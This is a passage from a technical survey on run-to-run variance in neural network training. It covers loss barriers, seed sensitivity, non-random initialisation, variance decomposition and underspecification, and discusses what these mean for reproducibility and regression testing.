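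Their main measure of difference is the loss barrier. Think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which every possible set of weights is a location. Two trained networks are two low points. If they lie in the same valley, the loss stays low along the straight line between them, and if a ridge separates them, it rises. For final weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the barrier is

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Bigl[\, \ell\bigl(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\bigr) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta') \Bigr]$$

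where $\ell$ is the loss on the training data and $\alpha$ is the position along the line. Kwok and colleagues calculate it at 11 evenly spaced positions. Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.92. The average of the two end losses is 0.12, so the excess at the halfway point is 0.80. If no other point gives a larger excess, the barrier is 0.80.

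A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. For example, a network with two ReLU hidden units and output weights of 1 computes $y = \phi(w_1 x) + \phi(w_2 x)$. Its output is the absolute value of $x$ both when $(w_1, w_2) = (1, -1)$ and when $(w_1, w_2) = (-1, 1)$, because the change only swaps the two units. Halfway between these settings, both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, the target is 1 for both, and the loss is half the mean squared error, then the two original networks have a loss of 0 and the halfway network has a loss of 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5.

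Kwok and colleagues checked for this by reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible and then measuring the barrier again, but the barriers did not fall. Their matching method is approximate and may have missed a better ordering, but it does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the perturbed networks probably compute different functions.

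### When a small change matters

In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, changing one of about a million weights at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The change was well below the level of ordinary hardware noise. The barriers were much lower when Kwok and colleagues applied the same perturbations after about 125 of 25,000 training steps. Halfway through training, only perturbations around 10% of the size of the initial weights created a barrier.

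Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and varied the seeds only after that. Accuracy still varied nearly as much as when the seeds differed from the start, so controlling only the early part of training is not enough for a tester who wants repeatable scores. This seems to contradict the result from Kwok and colleagues, but they made one change and then kept everything else the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen kept the random choices different for the rest of training. Summers and Dinneen also measured accuracy rather than whether models reach the same valley, and two models in the same valley can still label some images differently.

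Learning-rate warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, makes training less sensitive to perturbations. When Kwok and colleagues lengthened the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training, the barriers fell. They fell further when the researchers replaced the 20-layer network with a wider 8-layer one of similar total size, though this comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Combining the two changes lowered the barriers more than either alone, but a perturbation at the very start of training still produced a barrier.

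When Summers and Dinneen varied only the networks' width, the disagreement after a one-bit change fell from 38.0% at one eighth of the usual width to 3.8% at eight times the usual width. The wider networks were probably also more accurate, though, and networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree. Even at the largest width, a one-bit change caused as much disagreement as varying all the random choices together.

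### Pre-trained networks

Developers often train a network on a large general dataset (pre-training) and then continue on the task they care about (fine-tuning), so fine-tuning doesn't start from random weights. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during pre-training), perturbations of up to 1% left barriers of 0.00.

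The likely reason is that a pre-trained network has already passed through the sensitive period. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned from a checkpoint saved after only 0.24% of pre-training, the barriers were much closer to those of training from a random start.

More pre-training doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a language model, from published checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The most heavily trained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the tasks, including QNLI, in which the model must identify whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, was also less stable after longer pre-training when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. A vision transformer, which is an image model, had barriers about ten times as high with an extra round of training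 on the ImageNet photo collection as without it.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that these models had overfitted their pre-training data, which might make them brittle, but they didn't test this. Unstable models could still perform well. On QNLI, the 2-million-step checkpoint had the largest barriers and also the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% compared with 84% for the 20,000-step checkpoint.

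### How far the comparison with chaos goes

The butterfly effect is a term from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, where a tiny difference grows exponentially. In the simplest model, an initial difference of size $\|\varepsilon\|$ grows to about $\|\varepsilon\|e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps, where $\lambda$ is a positive growth rate. An initial difference 1,000 times larger should then lead to a difference 1,000 times larger at the same step.

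In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were almost indistinguishable. In one fine-tuning experiment, making the perturbation 1,000 times larger raised the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. The name "butterfly effect" describes the outcome, a large effect from a tiny cause, better than it describes how the difference grows.

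*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) provides some evidence of exponential growth on a smaller scale. It estimates that, at the learning rates where the network learned fastest, nearby training paths separated exponentially from nearly all starting points. These estimates describe growth while the difference is still tiny, so they don't contradict the results of Kwok and colleagues over a whole training run.

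Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose a different mechanism, which extends Kolen and Pollack's idea of competing solutions. They measure the probability $f(\varepsilon)$ that two starts no more than $\varepsilon$ apart in each weight end at different destinations, and fit

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

If $\phi$ is 1, halving the distance between the starting points halves the probability of different outcomes, but if $\phi$ is close to 0, moving them closer barely reduces it.

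The first experiment used a network with two hidden units, trained on eight data points without any randomness in the updates. At a learning rate of 2.7, the two units could become identical, become mirror images, or grow without limit, depending on the initial weights. The probability that a small error in those weights would change the outcome was proportional to the size of the error raised to the power 0.080, so halving that probability would require setting the weights about 5,800 times more precisely.

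Ly and Gong then trained a 12-layer network on MNIST images, half of them with corrupted labels, and defined its destination by which units in the last hidden layer had died out. Here the exponent was 0.000, with an uncertainty of 0.002, over ten orders of magnitude. Flipping the last bit of a weight changed the destination 47.7% of the time. This also happened on an ordinary processor with fully deterministic computation, so hardware noise was not the cause. They found the same general pattern across about 500,000 networks with various designs and datasets, including datasets with correct labels.

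A basin is riddled if every start leading to one outcome has starts leading to another outcome arbitrarily close to it. No computer can check arbitrarily small distances, and Ly and Gong claim only that their results for deep networks are consistent with riddling. Whether the basins are truly riddled hardly matters to a tester, because nobody can set a weight more precisely than its last bit.

Lower learning rates made the outcomes reproducible, but the networks usually trained less well. Summers and Dinneen saw no such benefit, perhaps because the lowest maximum rate they tried was still 0.10. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) also reports that training a small image classifier can be predictable or chaotic, depending on the step size.

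### Starting without random numbers

A formula can supply the initial weights if they only need to be unequal. Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova (2019), in *Non-Random Weight Initialisation in Deep Learning Networks for Repeatable Determinism*, tested this on MNIST with one hidden layer of 512 units. Setting every weight to 1 gave 10.1% accuracy after one epoch, about as good as guessing. Setting them all to 0.05 gave about 28%, even though the network included dropout, which can in principle make identical units become different. Evenly spaced weights rising from −0.05 to 0.05 gave about 95.5%, compared with 97.0% for random weights.

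The range of the sequence also mattered. A sequence from −0.05 to 0 reached only 11.35% accuracy. Pixel values are never negative, so with negative weights every hidden unit receives a negative total, ReLU turns it into zero, and the hidden layer can't learn.

Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova wanted repeatable training, but setting the initial weights by formula was not enough. Results still varied between runs until the researchers confined the program to one processor core at the highest priority. After that, five runs with the formula's rising sequence of weights all reached 97.84% accuracy, and five runs with seeded random weights all reached 98.05%. The seeded random weights were therefore just as repeatable as the formula.

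More elaborate formulas can match or beat random weights. *ZerO Initialization* (Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2021) uses only zeros and ones, apart from signs and scaling. Most layers start as the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. If a network's hidden layers are wider than its input, starting every layer this way leaves the extra units with nothing to pass on. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a hidden layer can learn only as many independent patterns as there are inputs. They therefore start the widening layer from a Hadamard matrix, a table of ones and minus ones that gives each unit a different mix of the inputs. The resulting networks were no less accurate than randomly initialized ones on several image datasets, including ImageNet.

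Zhao and colleagues' method also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds by 20% to 40%, and they attribute the remaining variation to the choice of batches. Removing randomness from the initial weights may not explain the reduction, because Summers and Dinneen found almost the same standard deviation when they fixed the initial weights and varied only the data order as when they varied everything (0.25 compared with 0.26). The particular starting weights that Zhao and colleagues chose may instead make training more consistent.

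Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*, fill a layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ units using sine waves:

$$W_{ij} = a \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi i j}{n} + \frac{2\pi i}{m}\right)$$

Each unit $i$ gets a wave of a different frequency, and $a$ sets the overall size of the weights. Across 11 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer, final accuracy with these weights was on average 4.9 percentage points higher than with the default random weights. The largest gains came from combinations that trained poorly to begin with. With the best optimizer for each network, the gain was 0.7 to 3.5 points. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues left out learning-rate schedules, which most developers use, so the advantage may differ in practice. Orthogonal initialization, a random method that makes the units' weights as distinct as possible, did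 slightly better than the wave-based weights on two of the five networks with their best optimizer.

A less radical option is to keep the usual distributions but draw the initial weights using a quasirandom sequence, which covers the range more evenly than ordinary random numbers. *On Using Quasirandom Sequences in Machine Learning for Model Weight Initialization* (Miranskyy, Sorrenti and Thakar, 2024) reports that this gave higher accuracy, or the same accuracy sooner, in 60% of 120 experiments.

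For regression testing, the one advantage of setting the initial weights with a formula instead of a seed is that an extra random draw elsewhere in the program can't change them. But the extra draw can still change the data order or dropout, and those changes can produce the full run-to-run spread even when the initial weights stay the same.

### Different weights, same behaviour

These experiments show that a tiny change in the initial weights can cause a large change in the final weights, but not that the change matters to anyone who uses the model. Kolen and Pollack wrote that their result has no significance for engineering applications, where only the solution matters, because anyone can copy a good set of weights once training has found it.

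Kwok and colleagues' results also show that the distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour. Their CIFAR-10 networks all had test accuracies between 88% and 90%, whether or not barriers separated them. The fine-tuned networks that ended about 40 units apart had no measurable barrier between them. In fine-tuned language models, distance and barrier had little or no correlation.

Testing whether two models behave differently requires comparing their outputs. Ly and Gong found that 12-layer networks trained from almost identical initial weights gave different answers to about 2.9% of inputs, however close the initial weights were. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, models disagreed on 10.6% of images, although their accuracies were nearly equal. A regression test that compares only accuracy could therefore pass two networks that disagree on a tenth of the images. Comparing weights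 instead would wrongly reject two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, which doesn't affect their outputs.

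## How much accuracy varies between identical training runs

Models with the same accuracy can differ in many other ways, but most tests check accuracy and most papers report it. Testers need to know how much accuracy varies between ordinary training runs, where no random choice is fixed, to set a sensible pass threshold. Measuring this variation is simple but takes a lot of compute, because it requires training the same system many times.

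### Six image classifiers, 16 runs at a time

Pham and colleagues measured this variation systematically in 2020. They trained six image classifiers in groups of 16 identical runs, using several versions of the underlying libraries. The 2,304 runs took more than six months of GPU time. They left the seeds free in some groups and fixed every seed in others, leaving only implementation randomness. For each network, the table shows the group with the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points.

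| Network and data | Best minus worst, free seeds | SD, free seeds | Best minus worst, fixed seeds | SD, fixed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST digits | 10.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| LeNet4, MNIST digits | 10.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5, MNIST digits | 90.4 | 38.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet38, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.7 |

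The final accuracy of the LeNet5 runs ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Four of the 16 runs stayed below 20%, not far from guessing, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the initial weights. With so few runs, the true rate of such failures could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

Excluding LeNet5, the largest gap is 10.8 points, between LeNet1 runs at 87.8% and 98.6%. This also looks like a training failure, though a partial one. One LeNet1 run got almost every image of one digit wrong, which lowers accuracy by about ten points. If one run were 10.8 points below 15 equal ones, the standard deviation would be 2.7, close to the reported 2.6, so the other 15 runs probably had similar accuracy. For these small networks, the standard deviation mostly reflects how often training fails.

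Fixing the seeds prevented the LeNet failures, but the accuracy of the three larger networks varied about as much with fixed seeds as without them. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit affects results as much as using a new set of weights. A tester who fixes the seeds of a WideResNet and expects 80.2% accuracy may get 77.3% from unchanged code. Making the computation deterministic as well would prevent this, but has its own drawbacks. The 2.9-point gap was the largest among 11 library versions; the average was a little over two points and the smallest was 1.6.

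Accuracy on single classes varied much more. In one group of fixed-seed WideResNet runs, accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a difference of 52.4 points. The test set had only 21 camels, so the worst run recognised eight and the best 19. Pham and colleagues argue that the small number isn't the cause, because the other classes have about as few images, but this only means that the other classes are noisy too. The standard deviation they report, 16.3 points, is better evidence for their claim. If success on one camel were independent of success on the others, the standard deviation could not exceed 10.9 points, so some runs probably were better at camels in general. However, camels were the most extreme of 100 classes in dozens of groups, so this result is weak evidence about a typical class.

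Training time also varied, even with all seeds fixed. The fastest ResNet56 run reached its best checkpoint in 2,986 seconds and the slowest in 7,324, so a test with a time limit can pass on one run and fail on another even if it doesn't check accuracy.

A spread of two or three points can reverse a comparison between two networks. Over 16 fixed-seed runs, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet38 averaged 90.3%. But the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run scored 91.4%, so someone who trained each network once could have concluded that ResNet38 was a point better. Pham and colleagues report an effect size of 1.7 for the difference. If the scores are roughly normal, comparing one run of each would give the wrong ranking about 11% of the time.

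### What developers expected

Pham and colleagues also emailed 19,333 people who had contributed code to deep-learning projects on GitHub, and got 901 usable replies. Of these respondents, 63.4% were unaware that training runs with a fixed seed can differ, and another 20.4% were unsure. When the seed isn't fixed, 31.9% were still unaware that runs can differ. Awareness had almost no correlation with deep-learning experience (0.03). Only about 5% of those contacted gave usable replies, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

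About 81% of the respondents' answers put the worst-case accuracy gap between runs whose random seeds were not fixed below five percentage points. Pham and colleagues count this as an underestimate, but it is correct for all three of the larger networks, though far too low for networks that sometimes fail to train.

Pham and colleagues sampled 454 papers from leading conferences and found 225 that trained and evaluated deep-learning systems. Only 19.5% of those used repeated identical runs. The share was 25.0% at software-engineering and systems conferences and 18.7% at AI conferences. Thirty-three papers used one of the same six networks and reported an improvement smaller than 2.9 points, and 23 of them had no repeated runs. Some of those 23 improvements may still be real, because 2.9 points is an extreme gap between identical runs. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two single runs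 of the same program would differ by more than two points only about 4% of the time.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 natural language processing papers and found that more than half used random seeds in risky ways, such as relying on a single fixed seed to make results replicable.

### Language models

Fine-tuned language models show the same mixture of small spreads and occasional failures. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds, which they call a variance, ranged from 0.07 points on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, to 18.2 points on one version of RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

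The most likely explanation for the standard deviation of 18.2 is that two of the five runs learned nothing. Zhou and colleagues don't give the individual scores, but two runs near 47%, about the level of guessing between two answers, and three near 84.5% would give both that standard deviation and the reported average of 69.6%. A score near 84.5% is plausible for a successful run because the five seeds averaged 84% on the other version of the same task.

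They also measured how often two models gave the same answer to a question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.24 points, yet two models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Their results for another task, MRPC, can't be right as printed. If two models are each correct on 90.3% of the items, both must be correct on at least 80.7%, but the reported figure is 52.3%. The seed 42, which many programmers use out of habit and some believe to be lucky, did no better across tasks than the other four.

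Pre-training from random weights is much more expensive, so repeated runs are rare. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight different seeds. Scores varied by up to four points on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, by up to three on BoolQ, and by up to nine on tasks where the model writes out an answer. They still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights. A measure based on the model's loss varied much less than most of the task scores, but Allen-Zhu considers it an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

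Papers that compare designs at this scale often report gains of about two points. If a four-point swing is the gap between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points. Detecting a two-point gain with 80% power would then take eight pre-training runs of each design, by the formula for comparing two averages. Allen-Zhu concluded that training at this scale can't reliably separate similar designs, and moved most of the comparisons to small artificial tasks.

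In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks interpreting differences between versions of the training data before checking how much scores varied between identical runs. When they repeated one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

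They describe training variance as roughly twice the error usually quoted for a benchmark of this size, which is ±3.4 points. This compares the full range of three scores with half the width of an interval. Comparing standard deviations gives a larger ratio. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across the three seeds is 4.4 points, or 2.5 times as much. However, three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for it, so the ratio could be close to one or far above two.

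The low run also left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Other properties varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically 132 to 152 words long. All three would therefore have passed a test of reasoning language, but one would have failed an accuracy test with a minimum score of 75.

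They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per version, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They didn't have the resources to run either number of seeds.

Some of the spread in published language-model scores arises after training, when models generate answers by random sampling. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine trained models on the same mathematics questions, using 20 different seeds for each model. The weights never changed, so all the variation came from this sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Retesting the same model reduces this noise with far less computation than retraining, and they recommend running tests this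 small at least ten times.

### Separating the sources of variance

A tester who sees two different scores would like to know whether to train more models, add test items or repeat the evaluation. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, answers this with a method from generalizability theory, which researchers have long used for exam scores and ratings. Let $y_{smr}$ be the result of training run $s$ on test item $m$ at attempt $r$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

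$$y_{smr} = \mu + a_s + b_m + (ab)_{sm} + e_{smr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how much better run $s$ is than the average run, and $b_m$ is how much easier item $m$ is than the average item. The interaction $(ab)_{sm}$ is the part of run $s$'s success on item $m$ that neither the run's general quality nor the item's difficulty explains. The term $e_{smr}$ is the difference between attempts by the same weights at the same item.

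As an illustration, suppose that two training runs produce agents that have to find an object on two maps, and that their chances of success are as follows:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Run B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Run A is five points better than average, and map 1 is 15 points easier than average. Adding these differences to the average gives a predicted success rate of 85% for run A on map 1. The true rate is 90%, so the interaction between run and map is five points. The noise is the variation between single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails.

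If the terms are independent, the variance of an average over $n_s$ training runs, $n_m$ items and $n_r$ attempts per item is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{item}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n_m}$$

More training runs shrink the first three terms, but only more items shrink the last one. The last term matters for predictions about new items, and it cancels when two programs are tested on the same items.

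Reveron-Fonseca estimated these terms for agents in XLand-MiniGrid, a simulated grid world. Each agent sees only the squares in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. One type of agent had a network with memory (an LSTM), and the other had a smaller network without memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained each type with the same 30 seeds, tested every agent on 64 new maps, and then repeated the test three times without changing the weights. Only noise differs between the repeats, so they separate it from the other terms.

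For the network without memory, the estimated variances were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for noise. The variance of one agent's score, from one attempt at each of the 64 maps, is therefore

$$0.0032 + \frac{0.0184}{64} + \frac{0.1313}{64} \approx 0.0032 + 0.0003 + 0.0021 \approx 0.0055$$

The square root is 0.074, a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Noise makes up 37% of the variance, and the rest comes from training. Three attempts per map reduce the standard deviation to 6.5 points, but no number of attempts can reduce it below 5.9, because the variance from training remains. Averaging 30 training runs, with one attempt per map, reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 points. But to predict success on new maps, the tester has to add 0.0911/64 to the variance to account for the maps. That term alone gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points,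 however many agents are trained.

The agents with memory succeeded on 84.0% of the maps and those without on 58.9%. If both types were trained on the same seeds and tested once on each map, 11 seeds would be enough to detect a true gap of ten percentage points, and 43 would be enough to detect a gap of five. Allowing three attempts per map would only reduce the 43 to 36. Estimating the gap to within five points would take 21 seeds for these 64 maps and 178 for new maps.

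Converting scores into pass/fail verdicts made the noise much worse. Reveron-Fonseca counted a run as having learned the task if it reached 75% success at two consecutive checks during training, each on 32 maps. That rule works like an assertion bound, so nearly identical scores of 74% and 76% can lead to opposite verdicts. Rerunning the same saved weights on the same maps with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. About 76% of the variance in the verdict was noise, although this share is itself uncertain, and detecting a ten-point difference in the proportion of successful runs would take 93 seeds instead of 11.

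Repeated runs can show that a gap is real without explaining it. The agents with memory were ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. But when Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the current step number, it came within 3.3 points of the agents with memory on a new set of maps, so most of their advantage came from having that information.

### Are lucky seeds better?

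In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers would treat a gap of this size as a significant improvement. Researchers disagree about whether a high score like the best one here is due to the seed or to the particular test set.

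Picard searched for "black swans", seeds with radically different results, and counts these extremes, about 1.8 points apart, as such. That gap is not very surprising, because ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would span about as much on average. It is more worrying that researchers can easily select such results without meaning to. A team tries many small changes to its network and keeps the best one. Even if none of the changes has any effect, each produces a new draw. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of ten draws is on average 0.35 points above the mean. Reviewers then select again, favouring high scores among the more than 10,000 papers submitted each year to the major computer-vision conferences. Picard concludes that many published results are probably overstated, but accepts that the methods themselves work.

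This evidence has limits, most of which Picard acknowledges. The networks were about as accurate as the best of 2016, and better-trained networks might vary less. But in 500 longer runs, the standard deviation was still 0.20 points, and it had stopped shrinking once accuracy levelled off. Picard also fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on ImageNet, with 50 seeds each. The standard deviation there was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst runs were 0.4 to 0.5 points apart. Each network's runs started from the same pre-trained weights except in the last layer, so accuracy could vary more when training from scratch.

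Because the spread persisted after training had converged, Picard also inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023) tested this inference in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found that it does not hold for ordinary training. Jordan trained a similar nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some seeds exceeded 95%.

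Jordan then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. If a lucky seed produces a better model, that model should do well on both. If scores are roughly normal, the best quarter of runs on the first half should be about 0.27 points above average on that half. The same runs were only 0.02 points above average on the second half. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

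The explanation is that each run makes its mistakes almost independently from one image to the next. Jordan gives the example of two images that 36.2% and 60.7% of the networks classified correctly. If the two successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Under full independence, the variance of the test score follows from the error rates of the individual images:

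$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of test images and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Whatever variance is left over must come from some runs being better in general. Jordan proves that the leftover, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Here that gives roughly

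$$\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.034$$

and Jordan's more exact figure is 0.033 points. In the terms of the XLand study, the seed variance is almost zero and nearly all of the spread is interaction between seeds and test images.

Jordan also explains why the spread on a test set can't simply be trained away. Take a task with two labels, and consider all the images that a share $q$ of runs label "cat". In many cases a share close to $q$ of those images really are cats, a property called calibration. A randomly chosen run is then wrong about such an image with probability

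$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

while the variance of its error on any one of them, across runs, is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. Averaged over the test set, and ignoring the tiny differences in true accuracy, the variance of the score is the error rate divided by $2n$. For an error rate of 4% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.14 points. In 511 two-label tasks that Jordan made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, this formula predicted the measured values very closely. So for a well-trained two-label classifier, a tester can get a rough idea of the run-to-run spread from a single run.

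Much of the spread that Pham and colleagues measured may also be test-set noise rather than differences in model quality. Their test sets had 2,500 images, a quarter as many as Jordan's, which doubles this noise. Scaling Jordan's result to that size and to the higher error rate of their ResNet56 gives roughly 0.4 points, compared with the 0.5 to 0.6 that they measured. The failed LeNet runs are different, since a model that can't recognise a digit will be worse on any test set.

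### Where the seed does matter

Jordan's result has exceptions. After only four epochs of training, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so stopping early leaves some models truly more accurate than others. Too high a learning rate has a similar effect. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance in true accuracy fivefold.

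When a model is fine-tuned repeatedly, the differences in test-set accuracy between runs may or may not reflect differences in true accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set but only 0.21 in true accuracy. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation on the test set reflected differences in true accuracy.

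The seed also matters more when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan doesn't know why accuracy varies more on the sketches. The result may not extend to measures other than accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), seeds that produced unusually robust networks on one test set also did so on a second for MNIST, but often not for Mars Frost, another image dataset.

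### Choosing the best run, or reporting only one

Pham and colleagues suggest that developers could take advantage of variance by training several times and keeping the most accurate model. Bethard goes further and argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. Whether this works depends on how much of the spread is real. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the measured scores and $\tau$ the standard deviation of true accuracy. If both are roughly normal, the best of ten runs will score about $1.54\,s$ above average on the data used to choose it, but on new data it will be better by only

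$$1.54\,s \times \frac{\tau^2}{s^2} = \frac{1.54\,\tau^2}{s}$$

Applied to Jordan's estimates, and assuming that the data used for the choice are as numerous as the test data, this gives the following gains in percentage points:

| System | $s$ | $\tau$ | Apparent gain, best of ten | Expected gain on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer network, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Nine-layer network, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
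| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Choosing the best of ten training runs, instead of training once, gives the fully trained image classifier about one more correct answer in 10,000. The extra runs are worthwhile for the larger BERT, although the normal approximation probably exaggerates the gain. Its accuracy could differ by more than 15 points between runs, which suggests that some runs failed. If so, the main benefit of retraining is avoiding a failed model. The first row is also a little misleading, because training for longer would help far more than choosing among ten badly trained networks. In every case, the best run's score is too high, so the chosen model needs to be evaluated on a fresh test set before anyone reports its accuracy.

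Jordan's result makes a single run reasonable for someone who only wants a model to use, provided that training is stable and the model will be used on the same kind of data as in the test. Another run would differ in true accuracy by a few hundredths of a point. A single run is much weaker evidence that one training program is better than another. The difference in score between two runs of the same 64-epoch program has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so about one pair in 20 will differ by more than 0.4. Picard's warning therefore applies to such comparisons even if Jordan is right that the noise comes from the test images rather than the seed. Picard asks researchers to report the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds. They should also report the number of runs, because the gap between the minimum and maximum tends to widen with more runs.

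The source of the noise matters to a tester who has to reduce it. With four times as many test images, the standard deviation for the 64-epoch network would fall from 0.149 to about 0.08 points, and a regression test would need less than a third as many training runs to detect the same drop. For the larger BERT, four times as many test items would reduce the standard deviation only from 2.24 to about 2.1 points. The tester would need more training runs or a more stable training process.

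## Repeated training runs: equal accuracy, different robustness and safety

Even a precise accuracy score measures a model's performance only on data like the test set. Training adjusts the weights to work well on such data, and many different sets of weights do. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore behave differently on pixelated photographs, on images from a new camera, or when a user asks for something harmful.

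### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training program underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$, the number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts reveal only this difference. Growth of about 10% a day fits both $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$, but infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and at 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent,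 the forecast depended on the value of $D$ they started from.

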